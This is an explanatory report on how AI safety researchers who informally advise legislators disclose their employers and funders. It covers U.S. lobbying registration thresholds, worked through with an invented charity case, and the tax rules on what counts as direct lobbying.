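# Disclosure Norms for AI Safety Researchers Who Informally Advise Legislators

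## Who advises legislators on AI, and what there is to disclose

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some also help legislators write laws. For example, a senator's aide might call to ask how companies test new models before release, or send a draft bill and ask whether its definitions would hold up. Informal advice is help that someone gives a legislator or staff member outside a hearing, a contract or a formal advisory committee. Many of the people who give it are institutional researchers, who are paid by a university, nonprofit institute or company to do research rather than to lobby.

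Disclosure norms are the rules and customs about what advisers reveal about their employers, finances and other interests, to whom, and when. Only some of these norms are law in the United States. Federal lobbying law applies to advisers only above certain thresholds, and a researcher who takes an occasional call from Congress will usually stay below them. Employers, funders and the advisers themselves set the norms that are not law.

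### Why offices ask for outside help

Legislators seek outside advice partly because there is so much AI legislation. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in the first part of 2026, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June, nearly 270 pages long, on governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The aides who handle these bills are often generalists. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that they come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI."

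Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on questions like these. Over 23 years, the office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee heads, overseen by a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. It cost $22 million a year by the time House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995, according to *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for rebuilding it. Moran adds that six of the largest technology companies together now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which comes to roughly 357 lobbyists for 535 members.

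Staff numbers have fallen too. Noveck (2025) testified to a House panel that committee staff had fallen by roughly 40 percent since 1980, and that staff at the three main support agencies (the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office) had fallen by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. The Belfer Center (2026), a research center at Harvard, reports that the House and Senate science committees each lost 42 percent of their staff between 1985 and 2015. These totals are a rough guide at best, since many of the lost posts had nothing to do with technology. Some staff have also been added. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full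 replacement for the closed office.

In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise "very important," but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. There seems to be no equally direct survey about expertise on AI. More recently, the consultancy Penta Group polled 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27 percent said that AI itself informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent a year before. That puts chatbots level with experts and web searches, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). The sample mixes Congress with the administration and the agencies, so it is only loose evidence about legislative offices, but it suggests that outside researchers are not an aide's only source.

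### What the advice consists of

Most informal advice takes the form of a call, comments on draft text, a memo, or an introduction to another expert, and these differ in ways that matter for disclosure. A call is quick and usually leaves no written record. Comments on draft text can affect the law most directly, because an aide can paste a suggested definition straight into a bill. The aide who asked for a memo may forward it to a colleague or to the legislator, who has never spoken to its author or heard who employs her. Introductions are the easiest to overlook. If the second expert agrees with the first, the aide may take that as independent confirmation, even though both may have the same funder.

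Congressional offices already sort their sources by role. The Belfer Center describes committee staff as evaluators of technical information and as connectors to experts in universities and the private sector. Offices regard academic, think tank and nonprofit staff as "educators, trainers, and influencers." The word "influencers" is fair, because advisers can easily move from explaining an issue to proposing policy, often at the office's request. *Speaking to congressional staffers about AI risk*, a first-hand account on the web forum LessWrong, describes a round of meetings in Washington in May and June 2023, held to raise awareness of AI risks and to learn how offices were thinking about them. Many of the people in those meetings asked for draft legislation. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had approved the trip but not ordered it, so an aide could reasonably have wondered whether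 the visitor spoke for the Center.

Companies and industry groups reach the same aides in other ways, such as briefings and travel. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other firms while some of the aides were working on a federal AI bill.

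### Who employs the advisers

An affiliation is any job, board seat, fellowship, advisory role or shareholding that connects an adviser to an interested party. An aide is most likely to hear about the adviser's employer, but how informative that is varies widely.

A company researcher's interest is easy to see. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also sells the chips whose export Congress wants to regulate. AI developers openly seek to advise politicians. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to explain AI, and its reasons for wanting the technology governed well, to serious candidates and officeholders of both parties. But the employer's name can also mislead an aide who assumes that, for example, an OpenAI researcher holds the company's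 position. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, observes that researchers at AI companies now shape policy in ways that sometimes differ from their employers' priorities.

Companies fund some professors' research, even when the professors' salaries come from elsewhere, so a university affiliation can sound more neutral than it is. In 2026, for example, the foundation Schmidt Sciences ran a joint call for research proposals on multi-agent safety with Google DeepMind and others, worth up to $10 million in total.

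Many AI safety specialists work at nonprofit institutes, and an aide usually learns more from knowing who funds the institute than from knowing its name. These specialists can also work with the companies they study. Redwood Research, for instance, received a $36 million grant in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The following summer, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyze an incident in which AI agents had hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

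Funding is hardest to trace for self-employed advisers. Some live on grants to individuals. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that Coefficient Giving supports, gives career transition grants of up to $200,000. An adviser on such a grant has no employer whose website an aide could check, and can accurately be called an "independent researcher" without the funder being named.

### Where the money comes from

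A funder is a person or body whose money pays for the adviser's work, directly or through the adviser's employer. In AI safety, a few funders supply most of the philanthropic money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a grantmaking platform that is itself one of the funders listed, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million. On these figures, Coefficient gave roughly 70% of the listed funders' total, though the bulletin warns of some double counting.

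Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also became the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, contributing $29 million alongside $34 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn. An institute that lists both organizations as supporters may therefore be receiving money from the same donor through both.

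Some of this money is directly connected to AI companies. According to Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife giving away* (2025), Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that is meant to reinvest its returns. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, owns a large part of OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Transformer calculated that the pledges would come to about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. By June, Fortune (2026) put the valuation at $965 billion, which would bring the pledges to about $96 billion if the founders' shares of the company had not changed. Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI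 safety.

A donor's shares could matter to a Senate aide. The worry is that a law that hurts AI companies also shrinks the fortunes that pay for safety research, and that researchers know it. This could affect researchers even if no donor gives an instruction. On the other hand, these donors mean to give most of the money away, and many of the groups they support want more regulation of the companies concerned. Both points can be true of the same grant. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it would donate any equity from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation and keep no financial interest. That removes one financial tie but doesn't affect any shares that individual donors own.

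Besides financial return, a funder can also want influence on policy. In a 2024 blog post, Berger credited the organization's AI grantees with helping policymakers respond faster to chatbots, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

AI safety nonprofits differ on whether they accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, does accept money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from the developers' employees when Transformer's article appeared in March 2026. Among funders, the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and from their staff. An aide can therefore learn very little about a group's funding from the label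 "AI safety nonprofit". The press has argued over what these financial ties mean since at least 2023 (Lazzaro, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*) and as recently as 2026 (Crozier, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

In this report, a conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could bias advice, whether or not it does. Saying that a researcher has one is therefore not an accusation. This definition is wider than some others. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* refers to "an actual or perceived conflict" between a person's private interests and official responsibilities, which suits a grantmaker. But someone who advises a legislator may have no shares or relatives in the AI industry and still have built a career on the claim that AI could be catastrophic, or that it could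 not. That is a professional stake, and perhaps an ideological one, and it is harder to disclose on a form than shares or family ties.

### Three kinds of disclosure

People who argue about whether an adviser "disclosed" something often mean different acts with different audiences.

The simplest form of disclosure is to tell the official during the conversation. At the start of a call with a legislative aide, the researcher says where she works, who provides most of its funding and what that person owns. The aide can then discount the advice, ask a sharper question, or call someone without the same tie, all before the bill's text is settled. The aide can do little more, because a Senate office has no power over a volunteer adviser. An organization can do more with its own staff. Coefficient's grant investigators list relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and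 its lawyers can recommend a second reviewer or take an investigator off a grant. A spoken disclosure also leaves no record, so a reporter cannot check it, and a colleague who receives a memo of the advice a week later will not know about the disclosure unless the memo repeats it.

Filing in a public register serves outsiders such as journalists and rival groups, who can search the entries and add up the spending. The main federal register exists under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires lobbying firms and employers of lobbyists to register and report. One filing reproduced on congress.wiki, an unofficial copy, lists a call with House staff about reproductive health research, meetings with Senate staff on a numbered child care bill, and correspondence on draft legislation. Transformer used such filings to report that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying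 in 2025, against $26 million for Meta. But the reports come out after the period they cover, too late to help an aide during the conversation, and they give the subject discussed but not the advice. Only those the law covers have to file, so a researcher who is missing from the register may still have talked to Congress.

The third kind is publishing funders on a website or in a document. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026), for example, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's principal supporters. Anyone can read such a page, including an aide before a call, but they have to think to look for it. A list of donors also does not show which offices the nonprofit's staff have advised or what shares a particular researcher owns, and it may be incomplete. Manifund noticed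 that Coefficient's public grants database omitted a $160 million grant that Coefficient had announced in July 2026. A statement inside the document itself has the advantage of reaching everyone who reads the document. Transformer's article on Anthropic donors, for example, includes a bracketed note in the running text that Coefficient is the publication's primary funder.

An adviser can do any one of these and neglect the others. For example, an institute may publish the names of all its donors, but if its researcher doesn't mention them on the phone with an aide, the aide still won't know who they are.

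### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a researcher works at a public charity, a kind of tax-exempt organization that may lobby within limits. Most of the charity's $8 million annual budget comes from one foundation, whose founder owns shares in an AI company.

The researcher works 520 hours in one quarter. She spends 20 of them on calls with a Senate office, 40 on a memo about a draft bill and 50 on background research. Her time costs the charity $150 an hour.

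## When federal lobbying law treats an adviser as a lobbyist

The charity in this hypothetical case would have to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), but only just. If the researcher had done her 50 hours of background research for a journal article instead of for the Senate office, the charity would fall well short of the thresholds. The LDA's thresholds are simple numbers, but an employer has to decide which hours to count, a difficulty researchers often face.

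### Why the law covers calls with staff

The LDA replaced the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946, which required people whose principal paid purpose was to influence legislation to register with Congress. Federal prosecutors charged several individuals and a Texas corporation, the National Farm Committee, under the 1946 act with failing to report money for a campaign to raise farm prices through legislation. Some of the money allegedly went to people who spoke to members of Congress in person, and much of the rest to getting others to write letters.

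A district court dismissed the charges and held the act unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), but only after reading the act narrowly, to cover people who collected or received money, with influencing legislation as a main purpose, and who meant to do it by communicating directly with members of Congress. The Court held that these limited disclosure duties did not violate the First Amendment freedoms to speak, publish and petition the government. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Harriss*, the act was meant to let Congress find out who was paying for lobbying, whom they hired and what they spent. The Court also considered the concern that some people would stay silent for fear of prosecution, but called this at most an indirect restraint resulting from self-censorship, in a passage reproduced in IATH's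 *United States v. Harriss*.

The act survived, but it was now easy to avoid. The House Judiciary Committee complained in its report *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* (1995) that the narrow reading left out all contacts with congressional staff and anyone who spent less than half of their time lobbying. The committee cited a 1991 finding by the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that almost 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organizations in a directory of Washington representatives had not registered. The LDA's "covered officials" include the employees of members, committees and party leaders, so an adviser who speaks only to aides can no longer ignore the law.

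### The test, step by step

The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page gives the statutory wording. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who keep the register, interpret it. The guidance is the most detailed official account of how the test works, but it does not have the force of law, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, not the two officers, enforces the act.

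The basic unit is the lobbying contact. This is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, rules, policies or programs, or about a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Proposals for legislation count too. The adviser does not have to take a side. A researcher who explains neutrally that a draft bill's definition of "frontier model" would miss several of the models it was written for has still communicated about the modification of legislation. (Under tax law, it matters much more whether she expressed a view.)

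An adviser can be a lobbyist only if a client employs or retains her for compensation, which excludes unpaid volunteers. An organization whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client, so a salaried researcher who calls a Senate office for her institute meets this condition even if she wasn't hired to lobby.

Self-employed advisers who live on grants are harder to classify. A foundation that pays an adviser to press for a bill on its behalf looks like a client, but one that covers her living costs for a year while she learns about AI policy probably isn't, because she would be speaking for herself when she called an aide. Similarly, a professor who calls her own senator as a private citizen is not obviously acting for her university. However, the statute doesn't define "on behalf of," and an aide who knows the professor only by her job title may not notice that she is calling as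 a private citizen.

To count as a lobbyist, the adviser must also make more than one lobbying contact, as almost anyone who advises regularly will. The second contact can come in a later quarter. Calls to two aides on the same day count as two contacts, while a call that drops and resumes can count as one. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House presume that conversations on different days are separate contacts, even with the same official. In one of their examples, an employee spends 25 percent of her time on a legislative issue but contacts her congressman only once, in June. Her company does not have to register until she contacts him again in August.

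To count as a lobbyist, the adviser must also spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. Congress shortened the period from six months to three in 2007, according to the amendment notes in OpenJurist's *2 U.S.C. § 1602*. Lobbying activities are the contacts themselves plus the work that supports them, including planning, coordinating with other people's lobbying, and research "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts."

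For someone who works 520 hours a quarter, 20 percent is 104 hours, or one full day a week. But the share is calculated separately for each client, so someone with a part-time affiliation can reach 20 percent with fewer hours. A professor who works five hours a week for a policy institute, or 65 hours a quarter, reaches it with 13 hours of calls and preparation, which would be only 2.5 percent of a full-time job.

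The same person has to meet both the contact test and the time test. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends 15 percent of her time for that client on lobbying activities. The other spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, whatever it earns. A research institute could easily end up in this position without planning to, if a senior fellow talks to aides for a few hours a week while an analyst writes the memos. The institute could then spend far more than $16,000 a quarter on the work and still not have to register.

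An organization that employs its own lobbyist has to register only if its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter, or if it expects them to. Those expenses include the time of colleagues who are not lobbyists, and fees to outside firms. In another of the guidance's examples, a trade association spends $8,500 on the work of its one lobbyist and $8,500 on a colleague who supports him. It has to register because the total is $17,000. For a lobbying firm, which includes a self-employed lobbyist, the threshold is $3,500 of income from the client.

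These amounts are so low that the pay of anyone who spends a fifth of their time lobbying will almost always exceed them, according to Inside Political Law, a blog by the law firm Covington. The money test therefore matters mostly to small organizations and nonprofits, including many AI safety groups. The thresholds rose from $14,000 and $3,000 on January 1, 2025, and change with inflation every four years, so the next adjustment should come in January 2029. An employer that meets all the conditions has 45 days to register, and that period can start before the second contact if the employer hires someone to make contacts.

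Congress does not appear to have changed this test since. The Senate passed two lobbying disclosure bills in December 2025, but both concern foreign agents, according to Inside Political Law's *Senate Advances Bills to Broaden Foreign Agent Disclosures in Lobbying Reports* (2026). One of them, S. 856, would require registrants to name any foreign government or party that helps direct their lobbying, even if it pays nothing. The bill was still pending in the House in June 2026, according to WTFVote's bill-tracking page, *Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act*.

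### Exceptions for testimony, publications and written answers

The act lists 19 kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts. Many have little to do with research, such as those for churches and for confidential agency proceedings. The table shows how the most relevant exceptions apply to a paid researcher discussing a federal bill on her employer's behalf.

| What the researcher does | Is it a lobbying contact? |
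|---|---|
| Testifies at a congressional hearing, or submits a statement for its public record | No |
| Publishes an article or gives a public speech about the bill | No |
| Takes part in a federal advisory committee | No |
| Asks an aide for a meeting, without trying to influence anyone | No |
| Emails specific information that an aide asked for | No |
| Gives the aide the same information by phone | Yes |
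| Sends a memo that nobody asked for | Yes |

The exception applies only to answers given in writing. If an aide asks how many companies have trained models above a certain size, a researcher who emails the number has not made a lobbying contact, but one who reads it out over the phone has. Aides often call because they want an answer right away, so the exception doesn't cover a lot of ordinary informal advice. A researcher who wants to use it can take the question by phone and reply by email, which also leaves the office with a record of what she told them.

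The exception covers only "specific information," which seems to include a number, a list of papers or an explanation of how companies test their models. It hardly covers a reply to "what should we do about AI?" Comments on draft text fall in between. If an aide asks whether a definition covers models with freely downloadable weights, the request is specific, but a researcher who replies with a rewritten bill has gone well beyond it. A cautious employer would treat the rewritten bill as a lobbying contact.

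Other exceptions are narrower than they may look. The exception for federal advisory committees rarely helps someone advising a legislator, because those committees advise the president and agencies. A published paper can call for a bill's defeat without counting as a lobbying contact, but if the researcher emails it to an aide with a private note about which clause to delete, the note probably counts.

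An excepted communication can still count toward the 20 percent threshold, because the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House treat it as a lobbying activity if it supports a lobbying contact. Their example is a call to check a bill's status before lobbying on it. By the same reasoning, some or all of the 30 hours a researcher spends preparing testimony may count if she plans to follow it with calls to the committee's aides about the same amendments. The hours don't count if she testifies and makes no such calls.

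The exception for public officials acting in their official capacity doesn't cover staff at state universities, because the act's definition of a public official leaves out people who work for a college or university. A professor at Berkeley, a public university, is therefore in the same position as one at Stanford, a private university.

### The hypothetical case, worked through

If the researcher's 20 hours of calls, 40 hours on the memo and 50 hours of background research were all for the Senate office, her lobbying activities took up 110 of her 520 hours, or 21.2 percent. At $150 an hour, they cost the charity $16,500. She also spoke to the office more than once on behalf of the charity that pays her. She is therefore a lobbyist, and the charity has to register because its costs are $500 above the threshold.

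Without the research, her lobbying activities take 60 hours, or 11.5 percent of her time, so she is not a lobbyist. They cost the charity $9,000, which is also under the money threshold.

Small differences in the hours matter too. At 106 hours she would still be a lobbyist, with 20.4 percent of her time, but the cost would be $15,900 and the charity would be exempt. One hour of help from a colleague at the same rate would bring the total to $16,050, and the charity would have to register after all. (A charity may also choose to measure its lobbying expenses by the tax definitions, which can give a different total.)

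So the result depends on why she did the 50 hours of research. Suppose she spent them in January on a study of how companies test AI models, and an aide first called about the subject in March. The research doesn't count, even if she quoted it at length on the phone, because she did it for another purpose. It would count if she had done the same reading to comment on a draft bill the aide had already sent her.

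Many cases are less clear. A policy institute may hope that Congress will use everything it produces, and its staff may expect to brief aides on whatever they find. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House advise that monitoring an issue generally counts as lobbying activity if future lobbying contacts are contemplated at the time. Read broadly, this guidance could cover much of an institute's work. But research meant for publication has a purpose of its own, and the statute has no formula for dividing hours between two purposes.

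The memo would not be a lobbying contact if it supplied specific information that the aide had asked for. The 40 hours of work on it would probably still count as lobbying activity, because the memo supported the calls.

Outsiders can't easily check what a researcher intended. The LDA has no special record-keeping rules, and a registrant only has to make a good-faith estimate of its expenses. An employer that wants to be able to defend its decision could ask staff to note the purpose of their research when they log their hours, since a note made at the time is better evidence than someone's memory a year later.

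### What a registered employer reports

After registering, the charity would have to file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report would name the researcher as a lobbyist and give the general subject, the specific issues with any bill numbers, and the chambers of Congress and agencies that she contacted. It would also give the charity's lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000, so the $16,500 would appear as $20,000. If she had worked for Congress or in a senior executive-branch post in the previous 20 years, the charity would have to disclose that. But the report would not have to name the Senate office or describe her advice.

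She and the charity would also each have to file a report on political contributions twice a year, even if they had made none. The charity would have to keep filing quarterly reports until it formally ended its registration, even for quarters in which nobody lobbied, which is a real burden for a small nonprofit with one busy quarter.

A registered employer must include the cost of lobbying activities by employees who stay below 20 percent in its reported total, but it does not report their names. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a defense contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to meet an official. The company reports the cost of his plane ticket, a share of his salary, and the time a research assistant spent writing his talking points, but does not list him as a lobbyist.

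When a researcher at a registered AI company occasionally briefs congressional offices, the company's lobbying report should include the cost of her time in its total, but readers can't tell that she was involved. The report may also omit the subject she discussed, because its issue section covers only the work of the company's lobbyists. If the only employees who discussed a particular bill were researchers who spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying, the company apparently doesn't have to list it.

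### What an aide can find out by asking

An aide can ask about an adviser's client during a conversation instead of waiting for a quarterly report. Under Section 1609 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code, printed in Justia's *Identification of clients and covered officials* (2023), anyone who makes an oral lobbying contact must, if the official asks at the time, state whether she is registered and identify the client she is speaking for. She must also state whether the client is a foreign entity and name certain other foreign entities with a direct interest in the outcome.

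This duty applies to unregistered advisers too, so it covers a researcher who spends only a few hours a year on such calls. Its weakness is that the official has to ask, and the required answer may be uninformative. The charity's researcher would have to name the charity, but would not have to mention the foundation that pays for most of its work or the founder's shares in an AI company. An aide can ask about those as well, but section 1609 does not oblige the researcher to answer unless a foreign entity is involved.

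Section 1609 requires even less disclosure for written contacts. Only registrants must identify anyone, and only when the client is foreign or another foreign entity has a direct interest. A US charity can email comments on a bill to a Senate office without making any statement under this section.

An adviser making a lobbying contact can also ask whether the person she is dealing with is a covered official, and that person or the office must tell her. This is useful when her contact is a visiting fellow or someone else whose status is unclear.

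### Why the register seldom names a funder

Under the registration rules on GovInfo, a registrant must name an outside organization only if that organization both contributes more than $5,000 in the quarter to fund the lobbying activities and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling them. The official guidance calls such a body an "affiliated organization."

A large funder can easily meet the $5,000 test. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a company that sets up a subsidiary with $1 million. If the subsidiary uses the money for salaries, including a lobbyist's, the parent has probably contributed $5,000 to the lobbying. The example is about companies, but a foundation that makes general grants to a charity is in a similar position. In the hypothetical case, the foundation provides more than half of the charity's budget, so its share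 of the $16,500 would be more than $8,250.

Active participation, the harder test, includes choosing the lobbyists, setting priorities among legislative issues and designing the strategy. Making donations, receiving reports and occasionally supplying technical expertise do not count. Whether a board seat counts depends on how much of the organization's work is lobbying and how closely the board directs it. A foundation that gives general support and reads the annual report is therefore a passive donor, and the charity does not have to name it. That would change if one of the foundation's program officers regularly helped decide which bills the charity's staff work on.

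If a client's public website lists a funder as a contributor, the registrant can usually give the web address on the form instead of the funder's name, even if the funder is active. The registrant loses this option if the funder controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which the guidance puts at about 20 percent.

The rule also does not cover individual donors, because it applies only to organizations and the act's definition of an organization excludes individuals. A billionaire who gives directly to a charity does not have to be disclosed under it, even if he chooses which bills the charity lobbies on. Separate rules cover foreign entities. In the hypothetical case, a search of the register would not turn up the person with the AI shares, because the foundation is a passive donor and its founder is an individual.

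The 1946 act applied to fewer people but required them to disclose more about their funding. They had to report the name and address of everyone who had contributed $500 or more, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that requirement in Harriss. The decision therefore did not prevent Congress from requiring more disclosure about funders in 1995. It is a weaker guide to whether Congress could require the same of researchers who only answer aides' questions, because it concerned people for whom influencing legislation was a main purpose.

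### How well the rules work

GAO audits compliance every year. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (June 2026), auditors took a random sample of 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports filed for the year to June 2025. They interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents to support the reports.

GAO estimates that lobbyists could supply documents confirming the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, all the issue codes in 87 percent and all the individual lobbyists in 80 percent. Documents also confirmed the contacts in 84 percent of reports that listed the Senate, 82 percent of those that listed the House and 81 percent of those that listed federal agencies. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for the agencies. An estimated 22 percent of reports may have omitted lobbyists' earlier government jobs. Four sampled lobbyists told GAO that they worked with an affiliated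 organization, and three of them had disclosed it. GAO had no independent way to check whether any other lobbyists worked with one.

Of 95 lobbyists who answered a question about the quarterly reports, 85 found them very or somewhat easy to complete. This is weak evidence against the view that registration is too burdensome for research groups, because most of the reports appear to have come from professional lobbyists working for outside clients. Judging by the names in GAO's list, only 11 of the 101 reports came from organizations reporting on their own lobbying.

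When a report is missing, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House write to the lobbyist. If they get no proper response within 60 days, they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office. They made 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and the missing reports had arrived in about 46 percent of these cases by December 2025. Many of the unresolved cases involve individuals who no longer lobby for the firm. The maximum penalties are $200,000 per violation in a civil case and five years in prison for knowing and corrupt violations, but the US Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions in 2025. Its enforcement consists mostly of emails, letters and phone calls from a small team with one full-time coordinator.

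All of these figures cover only people who registered or filed. The audit law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and never did, and GAO treats that question as outside its audit's scope. If an institute wrongly decides that its background research doesn't count and so never registers, it has no reports for GAO to sample, and nobody will send it a letter about a missing one. The 94 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many advisers are wrongly absent from the register. GAO's 1991 comparison with the directory of Washington representatives came closer to answering that question, but it tested the old law.

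## When tax law counts a researcher's advice as lobbying

A charity can be lobbying under tax law even if nobody on its staff is a lobbyist under the LDA. Without the background research, the researcher in the hypothetical case does not meet the LDA's time test. But if she used her 60 hours of calls and memo writing to argue for the draft bill, the full $9,000 cost of those hours counts toward the charity's lobbying limit, because the tax rules have no minimum number of hours or contacts. Conversely, with the research included, she is a lobbyist under the LDA, but if she only explained neutrally how the draft would work, the charity spent nothing on lobbying for tax purposes.

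Congress passed the LDA to make the public aware of paid lobbyists' efforts to influence officials, according to the findings at the start of the U.S. Code's *Title 2, Chapter 26*. Tax law instead limits how much a 501(c)(3) organization, whose donors can usually deduct their gifts, may spend on persuading legislators. Whether the adviser took a side therefore matters much more under tax law.

### What makes a message direct lobbying

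Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a message to a legislator or legislative employee is a direct lobbying communication only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on that legislation. A researcher who tells an aide how companies test models isn't directly lobbying unless the researcher also takes a position on a bill, even if the aide rewrites the bill because of the conversation.

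This test applies to private foundations and to public charities that have opted for the fixed spending limits in section 501(h) of the tax code. Other charities remain under an older, vaguer standard, according to *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued the rules. The examples here assume that the researcher's charity has opted in.

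Under tax law, legislation includes the work of state legislatures and local councils, so a call to an aide in Sacramento can count as lobbying, whereas the LDA covers only the federal government. But tax law leaves out most advice on agency rules. In one of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law on licensing day care providers, and an organization is not lobbying when it sends the responsible agency a detailed set of proposed rules a week later. A researcher who presses a senior federal official to tighten a rule on chip exports may be making lobbying contacts under the LDA, but she isn't lobbying for tax purposes.

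The laws also differ on testimony, which the LDA exempts. Under the tax rules, an organization engages in direct lobbying if it submits written testimony against a bill on its own initiative.

Comments on draft text are harder to classify. A few commenters asked the IRS in 1990 to define "reflects a view" in more detail, but it declined and left charities to work from examples. A researcher who tells an aide that a bill's definition would leave out several models has described the bill's effect. If she adds that the sponsor should widen the definition, she has probably expressed a view, since legislative action under the regulation includes amending a bill. The aide may take the description alone as the same advice. A cautious charity would count the explicit recommendation as lobbying, and might count the description too if it was already campaigning for a broader bill.

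### When an unintroduced proposal is specific

A bill counts as specific legislation once it is introduced. A proposal that hasn't been introduced also counts if it is specific and the organization supports or opposes it. Private foundations once had a narrower rule that covered legislation "to be submitted imminently." The IRS dropped the word "imminently" because people often fight over proposals long before they are introduced, and successful lobbying can stop a bill from being introduced at all.

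This matters a lot for informal advice, which often concerns drafts that only a few offices have seen. A charity can't avoid the rules by giving its opinion before a bill is introduced. If the researcher urged an aide to support the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, she would be referring to specific legislation even if no one had introduced it.

A proposal can be specific even if no one has drafted a bill for it. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization notes that State Z has passed a certain bill and argues that State A should pass a similar one. The proposal is specific even though no such bill exists in State A. By the same reasoning, advising a legislator to copy another state's AI law would count as a specific proposal.

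A slogan usually doesn't refer to specific legislation. The regulation gives the example of a pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send to their legislators, printed with "I support a drug-free America." The pamphlet doesn't refer to specific legislation because the phrase isn't tied to any one of the many pending drug bills. But a pamphlet supporting the "President's plan for a drug-free America" does, because people widely use that name for particular legislation before Congress. "Congress should take AI risk seriously" is like the slogan on the coupon. "Congress should make developers report every training run above a certain size" is much closer to a specific proposal, though the regulation doesn't define how much detail is enough.

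### Research that takes a side

A study can endorse a bill without counting as lobbying if it qualifies as "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research." To qualify, it must present the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. "Nonpartisan" here refers to this balance and has little to do with political parties.

The regulation illustrates this with a series of invented projects on pesticides, carried out while legislatures are considering restrictions:

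- Organization M sets out to show that pesticides are dangerous and supports bills to ban them, without giving readers enough facts to judge the pros and cons. Its project is outside the exception.
- Organization N also concludes that pesticides do more harm than good and that legislators should regulate them promptly. But its published report compares the effects and costs of leaving pesticides alone, controlling them and developing alternatives, so it qualifies.
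- Organization O distributes 10,000 copies of a fact sheet that cites experiments supporting its conclusion and omits the ones that dispute it. The fact sheet does not qualify.

An organization can also lose the exception because of how it distributes its work. In another example, a group broadcasts a program favoring pesticide restrictions at 8 on a Thursday evening and a program opposing them at 7 on a Sunday morning. The programs would have qualified if they had aired at comparable times. Researchers may present their results in private meetings, but not only to people interested in one side of the issue. A researcher who briefs the sponsor of an AI bill is therefore more likely to qualify if she offers the same briefing to the bill's opponents.

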